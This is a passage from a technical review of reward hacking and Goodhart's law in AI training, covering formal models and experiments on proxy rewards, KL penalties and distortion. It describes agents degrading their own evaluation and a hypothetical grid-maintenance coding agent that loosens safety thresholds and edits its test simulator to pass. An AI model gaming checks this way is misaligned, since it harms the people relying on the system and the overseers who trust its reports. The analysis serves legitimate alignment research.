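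Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that Baker's analysis is a special case of their own. Acting in several situations that the principal cannot tell apart is formally the same as working on several tasks that she cannot measure separately. They add that the drawback of strong incentives can be that the agent misleads the principal, rather than that the agent bears risk. If an agent can waste effort inflating the measure, the best bonus balances that waste against the useful work the bonus encourages.

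### From employees to trained models

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield applied the multitask result to AI in 2018. A designer can reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but rewarding it for making room for other drivers is harder. They suggest that the designer may need to weaken the reward for speed so that a less reliable reward for cooperation can have an effect. If the designer cannot reward an important outcome at all, it may be better not to reward a measurable one either.

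Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, put this argument into a formal model of AI training. It has five axioms:

1. The quality of an output has $N$ dimensions, and $N$ is at least 2.
2. The evaluation system reduces these to $K$ dimensions, with $K<N$.
3. The agent's division of effort responds to the evaluation.
4. The agent has a limited budget of effort, $B$, to divide among the qualities. For a language model, Wang and Huang have computation in mind.
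5. An agent with $T$ tools faces at least $T+\alpha T(T-1)/2$ dimensions of quality, where $\alpha$ is the fraction of pairs of tools that interact.

The principal values an output at $\sum_i w_i q_i$, where $w_i$ is the true weight of quality $q_i$. Effort $e_i$ produces quality $q_i=g_i(e_i)$, with diminishing returns. Wang and Huang then suppose that the agent behaves as if it were maximising $\sum_i \tilde w_i\, g_i(e_i)$, with these effective weights:

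$$\tilde w_i = \begin{cases}\lambda r_i+(1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if the evaluation covers quality } i\\(1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if it does not}\end{cases}$$

The reward weight $r_i$ is positive for every covered quality. The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, measures how much the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour, rather than the principal's own objective, which the agent has partly absorbed. The proposed way to estimate $\lambda$ is to compare the agent's behaviour with and without evaluation. As in the "as if" account of reward hacking, the agent need not want reward for the model to apply.

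Suppose a developer values polish, relevance and sound sourcing equally in a research summary. Raters favour polish too much, judge relevance correctly, and never open the sources. Let the effort budget be 100 and $\lambda$ be 0.8. Output is the square root of effort, so the agent divides its effort in proportion to the squares of the effective weights.

| Quality | True weight | Reward weight | Effective weight | Ideal effort | Actual effort |
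|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish | 1 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 33.3 | 65.3 |
| Relevance | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Sound sourcing | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 33.3 | 1.3 |

The developer's total value falls from 17.3 to 15.0, a loss of about 13%. Better polish doesn't make up for the poor sourcing because returns diminish, so the extra effort on polish achieves less than it would have on the sources.

### Why the uncovered qualities lose effort

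Wang and Huang prove in their Proposition 1 that, compared with the ideal division of the same budget, the agent spends less on every quality the evaluation omits, and the principal gets less value. Their proof relies on the ratio $D_i=\tilde w_i/w_i$, which they call the distortion index.

Assume that returns to the first bit of effort are high enough for every quality to receive some. The agent then divides its budget so that $\tilde w_i\,g_i'(e_i)$, the weighted return on a little more effort, has the same value $\mu^*$ for every quality. In the ideal division, $w_i\,g_i'(e_i)$ likewise has a common value $\mu^{FB}$ (FB stands for "first-best"). Dividing one condition by the other gives

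$$\frac{g_i'(e_i^*)}{g_i'(e_i^{FB})}=\frac{\mu^*/\mu^{FB}}{D_i}$$

Because returns diminish, a quality receives more effort than it should exactly when $D_i$ is above $\mu^*/\mu^{FB}$, a threshold shared by all qualities, and less when it is below. The agent's division of effort and the ideal one both use the whole budget, so the agent cannot give every quality too much. The qualities with the lowest index, which are the uncovered ones at $1-\lambda$, must therefore receive too little. The ideal division is unique, so any other division leaves the principal worse off.

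The argument depends on the shared budget, so the proposition does not apply to qualities that vary independently. For example, if length and accuracy vary independently, rewarding length need not reduce accuracy under a KL penalty. Wang and Huang accept that effort on a covered quality may also improve an uncovered one, as when careful reasoning makes an answer both more accurate and more coherent. They argue that this reduces the distortion but does not remove it, as long as some uncovered qualities do not fully benefit.

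Proposition 1 compares the trained agent with an ideal one, so it does not show that training left the principal worse off than before. The model leaves out any benefit from rewarding the agent, because the agent uses its whole budget with or without a reward and already has the principal's priorities without one. A developer would then do best not to train on the reward at all. In the research example, the developer's value rises from 15.0 to 16.7 with $\lambda=0.4$ and reaches the ideal 17.3 with $\lambda=0$. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model is more useful for deciding how strong a reward should be, because their bonus also motivates useful effort.

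### One score can be enough

The proposition concerns qualities that receive no reward weight. Wang and Huang present it as applying to any evaluation with fewer dimensions than the work, and say Axiom 2 allows any reduction from $N$ dimensions to $K$. But their effective weights allow only reductions that keep some of the qualities and drop the others.

A single score can cover every quality, and the principal's own objective is also a single number. If the developer's reward were the sum of polish, relevance and sound sourcing, all three effective weights would equal 1. The agent would spend 33.3 on each, so combining the three into one number would cause no distortion. The same holds for any number of qualities if the reward weights are proportional to the true weights.

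Wang and Huang anticipate part of this objection, replying that a single score controls only one of the directions in which quality can change. This is true, but the principal needs to control the others only if her own value rises fastest in a direction other than the one the score controls.

Rewarding every quality doesn't prevent distortion either. If the reward weights in the research example were 5, 0.1 and 0.1, the agent would put 99% of its effort into polish. The developer's value would fall to 11.3, below the 15.0 she obtained when the evaluation ignored the sources.

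*Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan, 2026) gives another example in which the weights decide the outcome. A designer wants an output split equally between two characteristics but can reward only two coarser features. Each desired characteristic contributes fully to a different feature, while a third, unwanted characteristic contributes a fraction $q$ to both. One unit split equally between the desired characteristics gives each feature 0.5, while one unit of the unwanted characteristic gives each feature $q$. At the paper's value of $q=0.6$, the unwanted characteristic scores higher on both features, so no reward that increases with the features can produce the desired mixture. If $q$ were 0.4, a reward that increased with both features could produce it, even though the number of features would be the same.

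The survey by Wang and colleagues likewise treats reward hacking as a natural consequence of compressing complex values into a score or a pass-fail check, though it counts compression as only one of several interacting causes. Compression does harm when it loses or misweights something the principal cares about. This remains a serious problem for RLHF because raters cannot reward qualities they do not notice, and Proposition 1 applies well to such qualities.

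### What the distortion index predicts

Wang and Huang also claim that the index predicts which qualities will receive too much effort. They say that when all qualities have the same production function, a covered quality receives more than its ideal effort if its index is above 1 and less if it is below 1. On this basis, they attribute sycophancy to a reward that overvalues pleasing the user, and padded answers to one that overvalues length.

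Effort on a quality rises above its first-best level when its index exceeds $\mu^*/\mu^{FB}$, which need not equal 1, so the claim that the threshold is 1 is false. Take three equally valued qualities with square-root output, an effort budget of 100, $\lambda=0.5$, and reward weights of 5, 1.2 and 0. The effective weights are 3, 1.1 and 0.5, and the threshold is about 1.87. The middle quality has an index of 1.1, but its effort falls from 33.3 to 11.6 because the quality with weight 3 receives 86% of the budget. A threshold of 1 can also wrongly predict that effort will fall. With reward weights of 0.8, 0.2 and 0, every index is below 1, yet effort on the first quality rises from 33.3 to 57.0.

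In the research example the threshold is 1, so relevance, with an index of 1, kept its ideal share. In general, the threshold depends on all the weights, so a developer cannot tell from one quality's index alone whether the agent will give that quality more than its ideal share.

Wang and Huang also claim that a quality with a higher index receives more effort than one with a lower index. The claim also requires equal true weights. Suppose one quality has a true weight of 4 and an effective weight of 2, and another has a true weight of 1 and an effective weight of 1.5. Their indices are 0.5 and 1.5, but with square-root output the first still receives 64% of the effort. Its ideal share is 94%, so the index does correctly identify the neglected quality.

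They say a developer can compute the index before releasing a model. It requires a list of qualities, the principal's true weights, the reward weights and $\lambda$. They propose to get the true weights from experts or users, and the reward weights by differentiating the reward model or by changing its inputs and observing the score. But a reward model takes text as input, and the text contains no number for "sound sourcing" that one could increase slightly. Someone would have to write pairs of answers that differ only in sourcing. The developer must also think of a quality before she can discover that the reward neglects it.

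*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents a software library for examining reward models that includes a "distortion index" based on Wang and Huang's. Unlike theirs, it measures how poorly a set of test probes covers each quality. If the probes cover polish well and the reward model greatly overvalues it, polish would score low on Nadaf's index and high on Wang and Huang's.

Nadaf's tests are also a reason to be cautious about inferring reward weights from a reward model's internals. He compared how much each component of the network added to the score with how much the score changed when he altered that component, using about 695 pairs of answers for each of two open reward models. The average rank correlation was −0.256 for one model and −0.027 for the other, so a component's apparent contribution was a poor guide to its effect. Nadaf tested parts of a network rather than qualities of an answer,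 but a developer estimating reward weights would also be wise to check them by experiment.

### More tools and more qualities to check

Wang and Huang's Proposition 2 concerns agents that use tools such as search engines and databases. Each tool adds at least one quality to evaluate, such as how well the agent uses it. Each interacting pair adds another, such as whether the agent passed a search result correctly to the database. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of tools. Wang and Huang argue that evaluation budgets grow more slowly, because connecting a new tool takes about the same amount of work each time, while testing it with all the existing tools takes more each time.

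If half of all pairs of tools interact and the developer can check two qualities per tool, she can cover at most 62% of the qualities with ten tools, 8% with a hundred and 0.8% with a thousand. Under these assumptions, coverage approaches zero as the number of tools grows. But coverage, $K/N$, only counts qualities, and one check of whether the finished task succeeded may reward many interactions together.

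The last part of the proposition states that, with enough tools, distortion will exceed that of any more complete evaluation. Wang and Huang base this on Proposition 1, which shows that distortion exists but not, as they say, that it rises as coverage falls. The table below gives the principal's loss for equally valued qualities with square-root output and $\lambda=0.8$, under two assumptions about the reward.

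| Share of qualities covered | Loss if each covered quality keeps a reward weight of 1 | Loss if the total reward weight stays constant |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 17% | 22% |
| 10% | 24% | 62% |
| 1% | 7% | 88% |

If each covered quality keeps its reward weight, the loss eventually shrinks towards zero as the evaluation covers a smaller share of qualities. When it covers one quality in a hundred, the agent puts about 20% of its effort into that quality and divides the rest evenly among the other 99, as the principal would want. If the same total reward weight is instead spread over fewer and fewer qualities, the agent puts almost all its effort into the covered quality when only one remains. Wang and Huang do not specify how reward weights change as tools are added, so their claim of ever-increasing distortion does not follow.

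The table also contradicts their claim about combining remedies. They state that wider coverage and a lower $\lambda$ are complements, meaning that each makes the other more valuable, and they express this as a positive cross-derivative of the loss in incompleteness and $\lambda$. That sign would make them substitutes, since wider coverage would then help most when $\lambda$ was high. The cross-derivative also cannot be positive everywhere. The loss is zero at any coverage when $\lambda=0$, so a positive cross-derivative would make the loss rise with incompleteness for every higher $\lambda$. With fixed reward weights, however, the loss falls from 24% to 7% as coverage drops from 10% to 1%.

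Wang and Huang leave experiments to future work, but they suggest giving the same model larger and larger sets of tools and measuring qualities that the evaluation does not reward. If they are right, those qualities should deteriorate as the number of tools grows.

### Could an agent degrade its own evaluation?

So far the agent has taken its evaluation as given. Wang and Huang call this the Goodhart regime. In what they call the Campbell regime, the agent also spends some of its effort making its work harder to assess. They conjecture that an agent moves from the first regime to the second once its budget $B$, which here stands for its capability, passes a threshold. Below the threshold, the agent gains more from effort on the work itself than from effort on confusing the evaluator, but returns to the work diminish, so above the threshold it gains more from confusing the evaluator.

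They also conjecture that a "capability trap" may exist just above the threshold, where a more capable agent leaves the principal worse off because the evaluation deteriorates faster than the agent's work improves. They compare this to the "treacherous turn", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an AI system that cooperates while it is weak and turns against people once it is strong. In their version, the agent's objective stays the same and only its capability changes.

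Wang and Huang say that they have not proved either conjecture. The agent in their main model also has no reason to weaken its evaluation. When the evaluation stops covering a quality, the effective weight on that quality falls from $\lambda r_i+(1-\lambda)w_i$ to $(1-\lambda)w_i$, which can only lower the total the agent maximises. They therefore need an extra payoff from confusing the evaluator, and they assume, without deriving it from the model, that this payoff grows with capability. An agent might gain in this way if a confused rater scored bad work as good, but the reward in their model depends on true quality, so it excludes such mistakes.

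They also make a weaker assumption, that the evaluation covers the same amount or less as the agent becomes more capable. This is easier to accept because it doesn't require the agent to act strategically. A more capable agent may write longer programs and more intricate arguments because the task calls for them, and a rater who still has one hour will check a smaller share of the work.

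## When does optimising a proxy leave the principal worse off?

Training on a flawed reward may improve a model less than it could have, or it may make the model worse than before. Only the second outcome gives the developer a reason not to train at all. To tell the two outcomes apart, we must compare the trained model with its starting point, not with an ideal agent as Wang and Huang did.

### A reward that leaves something out

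In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) track the principal's utility from an initial state as an agent optimises an incomplete proxy. The world has $L$ attributes, and the principal's utility $U$ rises with each. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another. Each attribute has a minimum value, $b_i$. The agent's proxy depends on fewer than $L$ attributes, and the agent changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as resources allow.

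In their example, a designer builds a system that recommends content. She values ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being equally, so her utility is their sum. Users have limited attention, which the model represents by capping the sum of the squares of the four attributes at 100. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, and the designer rewards only revenue and engagement.

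Suppose no attribute can fall below zero and the system starts with plenty of diversity and well-being but little revenue or engagement. The table shows a path along which revenue and engagement rise together.

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best for the designer | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
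| Back to the starting utility | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Proxy optimum | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimisation helps the designer at first and harms her late in the process. An agent that stopped at 99% of the maximum proxy score would leave her as well off as she was at the start. The last 1% lowers her utility by 1.9 units, because raising revenue from 7 to 7.07 uses as much of the budget as the last unit of diversity.

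They prove in Theorem 1 that if the agent's optimisation settles at a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its floor. If a missing attribute were still above its floor, the agent could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. This would increase the proxy, so the state could not have been final.

This result alone doesn't show that the designer loses. If the system had started with no revenue or engagement and with 5 units each of diversity and well-being, her utility would have risen from 10 to 14.1.

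Theorem 2 gives a condition for unlimited losses, which is that for every utility level $u$, the set of feasible states worth at least $u$ is compact (closed and bounded). Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. If the condition holds and a neglected attribute can fall far enough, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually brings utility down to any given level or below. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse.

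Diminishing returns usually produce this situation. The condition fails if the trade stays worthwhile however far it goes. If a unit of revenue were always worth two units of well-being to the designer and always reduced well-being by one, she would keep gaining however far well-being fell. In the recommendation example, the floor at zero limits her loss.

RLHF only partly fits the model. The qualities of a reply compete for limited space, as the model assumes, but the theorems also assume that the agent optimises the proxy completely. In RLHF, a KL penalty discourages the policy from moving far enough from its starting point to do that.

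The designer can also change the proxy as circumstances change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the utility gained from a small increase in it, divided by the resources that increase uses. In the example, an attribute at level $s$ has sensitivity $1/(2s)$, which at the start is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and 0.07 for diversity and well-being. Theorem 3 states that if the proxy contains the most sensitive attributes and the agent wastes no resources, small enough increases in the proxy also increase true utility. The designer was therefore right to reward revenue and engagement at first. Once all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal and the theorem no longer guarantees a gain, so she should stop the agent or change its reward.

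The condition about waste is essential because, without it, an agent could destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue. In the worst case, the designer would do best to switch the agent off immediately.

The designer can also forbid the agent to change anything the proxy leaves out. This prevents a loss, but in the example it also prevents any gain, because diversity and well-being already use 98 of the 100 units. She does better by combining the two methods. If she lets the agent trade diversity for revenue while the other attributes stay fixed, and then well-being for engagement, she reaches the best state. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeatedly pairing the most and least sensitive attributes in this way reaches an optimum. However, this requires the designer to know how much she would currently value an increase in each attribute, including the ones she left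 out because she could not measure them.

### Why almost every proxy is hackable

A reward can also cover everything the principal cares about and still weigh it wrongly. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, look for proxies that are safe however an agent optimises them. They call two rewards *hackable* if some change of policy raises one and lowers the other. Writing $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for the average rewards that policy $\pi$ earns, this means that there are two policies with

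$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

If there are no such policies, the rewards are *unhackable*. A change that raises one reward and leaves the other the same is allowed.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with three rooms, where each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. Suppose the robot earns 1 for cleaning the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen. As long as it either cleans a room or doesn't, no change that raises its reward makes the owner worse off. If it earned a reward only for the attic, it would earn more by cleaning the attic alone than by cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer those two clean.

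Even the two-room reward becomes hackable once the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic 90% of the time, earns an average reward of 0.9 and is worth 1.9 to the owner. If it stops cleaning the kitchen and cleans the attic every time, its reward rises to 1 but its value to the owner falls to 1.

A language model's policy is random, so optimising a reward model can lower the true reward even if the reward model ranks every answer correctly. Suppose three answers have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and the reward model scores them 0, 1.5 and 2. A policy that gives the worst answer 40% of the time and the best answer 60% of the time averages 1.2 on both measures. Moving all the probability to the middle answer raises the proxy to 1.5 and lowers the true reward to 1. To be unhackable, the reward model would have to match the relative sizes of the gaps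 between the true rewards as well as their order.

The general argument relies on average reward being linear in the probabilities. Suppose the true reward and the proxy never conflict and neither is constant. Then some policy is best on both and another is worst on both, and mixing these two in every proportion gives a scale from worst to best. Any other policy matches some mixture on the true reward and some mixture on the proxy. If those mixtures differed, a mixture halfway between them would beat the policy on one reward and lose to it on the other, which would be a conflict. So every policy has the same position on the scale for both rewards, and the two rewards rank all policies identically.

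Skalse and colleagues prove a version of this for any set of policies that contains an open region, where the probabilities can vary slightly in every direction. It therefore doesn't help to consider only policies that score close to the maximum or only nearly deterministic ones. For a finite list of policies, they claim that there is always a safe proxy whose ranking differs from that of the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this claim by requiring that the policies, each represented by how often it visits each state and takes each action there, not all lie on one line. This condition excludes a list of only two policies, because if one is truly better, any proxy that distinguishes them must either agree with the true reward or reverse it.

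Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, and that developers should validate a trained policy before deploying it. They acknowledge that a hackable reward is far from certain to produce hacking. Under their definition, a proxy is hackable if it and the true reward rank even one pair of policies in opposite order, however small the loss and however unlikely training is to find those policies. The recommender's reward was hackable from the start, yet the first eight points of proxy gain helped the designer. Since nearly every reward is hackable in this sense, a developer cannot use the definition to decide which of two imperfect reward models is better.

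### What a correlated proxy guarantees

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a weaker standard based on the reference policy. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward when the agent follows the reference policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimising this proxy yields a lower true reward than the reference policy.

In one example, a designer wants short commutes and rewards self-driving cars in a traffic simulator for raising the average speed of all vehicles. In ordinary driving, higher speeds correlate with shorter commutes. But the optimised cars block the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway flows freely and the average speed rises, while the drivers behind them wait indefinitely. Human drivers almost never do this, so the designer could not have foreseen the problem from the correlation in ordinary driving.

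Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on the change in true reward. Let $\Delta u$ and $\Delta r$ be the changes in average true and proxy reward, $\sigma_u$ and $\sigma_r$ their standard deviations under the reference policy, and $\rho$ their correlation. For a language model answering prompts, the result is

$$\frac{\Delta u}{\sigma_u}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\Delta r}{\sigma_r}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right),\qquad \chi^2=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]-1$$

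with the last average taken over prompts as well. The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$, like the KL divergence, measures distance from the reference policy, but it grows much faster when the policy favours responses that used to be rare.

The result follows from a bound on the part of the proxy that the true reward does not account for. When both rewards are measured in standard deviations, this part has variance $1-\rho^2$ under the reference policy. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, changing the policy can raise the average of this part by at most $\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\chi^2}$. Any further gain in the proxy must come from the true reward.

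Best-of-$n$ sampling shows how quickly the guarantee stops holding. The table gives gains in standard deviations, assuming a correlation of 0.8 and normally distributed proxy scores.

| Responses drawn | Gain in proxy | $\chi^2$ | Guaranteed change in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.3 | at least 0.44 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 7.3 | at least 0.19 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 31.3 | at least −1.26 |

The negative figure means that a correlation of 0.8 no longer rules out a loss. The bound allows for the worst errors compatible with that correlation, but actual errors may be milder, so a loss may not occur. A developer also has to estimate the correlation, perhaps by asking experts to carefully grade a sample of the reference model's answers.

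A higher correlation allows a stronger guarantee. With $\chi^2=1$, the bound can promise at most 0.27 standard deviations when $\rho=0.5$ and 0.5 when $\rho=0.8$. (Laidlaw and colleagues describe the bound as decreasing in the correlation, but their formula for its maximum increases.)

Laidlaw and colleagues also tested RLHF, using a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The reference policy had a true reward of 16.37. Training without a penalty reduced the median to 9.16, while a KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and a chi-squared penalty raised it to 16.94. Both penalties prevented hacking, but the difference between them is smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty. The results are for each penalty at its best strength, which a developer could not choose as well without observing the true reward.

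### Goodhart's law

Whether optimising a proxy leaves the principal worse off depends on the errors in the proxy. Researchers often discuss these errors under the name Goodhart's law, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart made the original observation about monetary policy in 1975, noting that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone relies on it for control.

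David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law in 2018, and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises them. *Regressional* Goodhart occurs because a proxy tracks the goal imperfectly, so the highest scorer was probably also somewhat lucky. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. In *extremal* Goodhart, optimisation reaches unusual cases where the proxy no longer tracks the goal, such as cars parked on an on-ramp.

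*Causal* Goodhart arises when the proxy is correlated with the goal but does not cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, applies this to a reward model that favours length, where selecting for a high score produces longer answers that are no better. In *adversarial* Goodhart, an agent deliberately manipulates the proxy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton considered the models in their experiments too weak to do this, and warned that their results might not hold for models that could.

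The simplest regressional case never harms the principal. Suppose the proxy is $r=u+\varepsilon$, where the true reward $u$ and the error $\varepsilon$ are independent and each follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean zero. The average true reward among responses with proxy score $r$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}[u\mid r]=\frac{\sigma_u^2}{\sigma_u^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}\;r$$

If the two variances are equal, half of every gain in the proxy is a gain in true reward. The same holds for training with a KL penalty, where the optimal policy raises the average proxy reward by $(\sigma_u^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2)/\beta$ and the true reward by $\sigma_u^2/\beta$. Lowering $\beta$ increases both in the same proportion. With a correlation of 0.8, best-of-64 would raise the true reward by 1.87 standard deviations, although the guarantee in the table no longer applies at that point.

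A developer can correct for this kind of noise by multiplying every score by the fraction in the formula. The scores then predict true reward correctly on average, which makes the developer's estimates less optimistic. The correction doesn't change the order of the scores, though, so best-of-$n$ still returns the same answer.

### When extreme scores come from extreme errors

A proxy's errors don't have to follow a normal distribution. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the effect of too much optimisation depends on how often extreme errors occur. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which it is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful.

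In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study KL penalties when the reference policy's scores are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of a score above $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows. They prove that there are then policies with an average score as high as one likes and a KL divergence from the reference policy as close to zero as one likes.

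Such a policy nearly always behaves like the reference policy but very occasionally gives an answer with an enormous score. Suppose it scores about $t$ with probability $10/t$, which adds about 10 to the average score. The table gives the KL divergence when the reference policy's score exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$ (a heavy tail) and with probability $e^{-t}$ (a light tail).

| Score $t$ | How often the policy produces it | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
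|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the light tail, a gain of 10 requires about 10 units of divergence, however the policy obtains it. With the heavy tail, the same gain requires almost none. If the extreme scores come from extreme errors, the rare answers that receive them may be worthless. The other answers are unchanged, so the true reward stays near its starting level.

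Kwa and colleagues use the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for an outcome in which the average score rises sharply but the principal gains nothing. The principal usually misses a gain rather than suffering a loss, because a policy that changes one answer in 100,000 cannot do much harm unless a single bad answer can be disastrous. In RLHF, a small KL divergence and a high score together therefore do not show that the model has improved.

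Light-tailed errors give a much better outcome than heavy-tailed ones if they are also independent of the true reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that in this case, if the true reward has no upper limit, it grows without bound under the optimal policy as $\beta$ approaches zero. They find a similar contrast when a developer keeps only responses that score above a threshold and then raises the threshold.

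They prove that the harmless-looking, high-scoring policies exist, but not that training finds them. They think the score and the divergence are more likely to both keep growing under an ordinary KL penalty. They are more worried about developers who hold the divergence at a fixed value. The policy can then raise its average score by making its rare errors more extreme and letting the quality of its other answers decline.

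Kwa and colleagues tested two real reward models for heavy tails, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked light-tailed, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that Starling would score as highly as possible. Using the best of these 1% of the time would have raised the average score by only 0.026 while adding 13.35 units of KL divergence. These results are reassuring about two small models, though light-tailed scores only suggest light-tailed errors.

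A reward with a minimum and a maximum, such as a mark out of ten, removes the problem of heavy tails. If training also uses a KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$, the optimal policy can raise the probability of a response by a factor of at most $e^{R/\beta}$, where $R$ is the difference between the highest and lowest scores. With $R=5$ and $\beta=1$, the limit is 148, so a response that starts with a one-in-a-million chance ends with less than a one-in-6,000 chance. With $\beta=0.1$, the limit exceeds $10^{21}$ and offers no practical protection.

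Even so, a limited reward can cause a real loss if its errors depend on the quality of the answer. Suppose 45% of a model's answers are poor, with a true reward and score both equal to 0, and 50% are good, with both equal to 1. The remaining 5% are persuasive but harmful, with a true reward of −1 and a score of 2. The score correlates at 0.38 with the true reward. The average true reward rises from 0.45 with a single draw to 0.62 with best-of-3, then falls to 0.33 with best-of-8 and −0.12 with best-of-16.

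This case is probably closer to RLHF than the one with independent errors, because raters tend to miss the same kinds of mistake each time. Kwa and colleagues accept that independence does not seem to hold in practice, and *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) offers a formalisation that does not assume it.

### Could the loss be catastrophic?

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider agents far more capable than today's. They study *consequentialist* objectives, which score outcomes regardless of how the agent brought them about. Such objectives are attractive because a designer can reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one.

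Marklund and colleagues compare two outcomes that don't depend on knowing the designer's preferences. The *contemporary value* is the best result available without any information about the environment or those preferences. For example, a robot that runs an untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but safe. The *primordial value* is the best result from fully optimising an objective unrelated to the designer's preferences. For example, a superintelligent robot that maximised a random function of its camera images might rearrange the world to do so. Marklund and colleagues have in mind settings where the primordial value is far lower than the contemporary value, and they define catastrophe as performance below a threshold $V^\dagger$ between the two.

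Their main theorem concerns how much information about the designer's preferences a proxy must contain if an agent that maximises it is to avoid catastrophe. In bits, it is at least

$$\frac{1}{p}\;D\big(V^\dagger \,\|\, q\big)$$

Here $p$ is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. $q$ lies slightly above the primordial value, and $D$ is the KL divergence between two coin tosses that land heads with probabilities $V^\dagger$ and $q$. With $V^\dagger=0.5$ and $q=0.01$, $D$ is 2.3 bits. If $p$ is one in a billion, the proxy then needs at least 2.3 billion bits. A rater's choice between two answers supplies at most one bit, so a designer relying on comparisons alone would need billions of them. She needs so much information because she doesn't know which outcomes will be attainable, and so has to identify a great many acceptable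 ones.

One example of the danger is a coding agent that maintains software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then modifies the simulator so that its code still passes, neither of which an incompetent agent could have done.

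Marklund and colleagues state that their results apply to "any objective produced by modern industrial AI development pipelines". Their definitions may be that broad, but their theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other. Language models and reward models, however, depend on generalising from one case to similar ones. In a second theorem, Marklund and colleagues let the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes. They argue that the required information could still be enormous, but this assumes that a whole group is no easier to reach than a single outcome in it. A group can be easier to reach, because a correct answer to a question can take thousands of forms and a model needs to produce only one of them.

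The bound is also weak for a single reply to a given prompt. If the outcome is the text of the reply, the policy can produce any outcome with certainty, so $p$ equals 1 and the requirement falls from billions of bits to 2.3. Information also comes from pretraining as well as from comparisons, since a reward model usually begins as a language model that has already learned a great deal about people's values from text.

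The assumptions are more plausible for an agent that works for weeks with access to other systems. Its outcomes include how people and software respond, and any exact sequence of events is very unlikely. Competently pursuing the wrong goal could also do much more damage than behaving randomly. Two further assumptions are still doubtful. One is that the designer fixes the reward in advance, since developers can revise it. The other is that the agent maximises the reward with full knowledge of its environment.

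Marklund and colleagues also prove that limited optimisation can help. Even when a proxy can carry very little information, some combination of proxy and KL penalty strength improves on the contemporary value, provided that the best uninformed policies are not all equally good. They call this Goldilocks' law. It shows that a suitable strength exists, but a developer who cannot observe the true reward still has to find it.

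They acknowledge that developers usually stop training early and deploy a model with fixed parameters, and that such a model does not explicitly optimise any objective while in use. The model might still behave as if it did, and they do not settle when it would be safe.

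## How does true quality change as optimisation increases?

In 2020, researchers at OpenAI used human comparisons to train language models to summarise Reddit posts. They optimised several policies to different degrees against one reward model and asked people to judge the summaries. People preferred the summaries from lightly optimised policies to those from the starting model. With further optimisation, the reward model predicted more improvement, but people liked the summaries less. The project's final models were not optimised that far, and people preferred their summaries to the human-written ones in the dataset.

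The theory of imperfect proxies allows for a peak like this but does not predict where it will occur, so researchers have to find it by experiment.

### A gold reward model in place of raters

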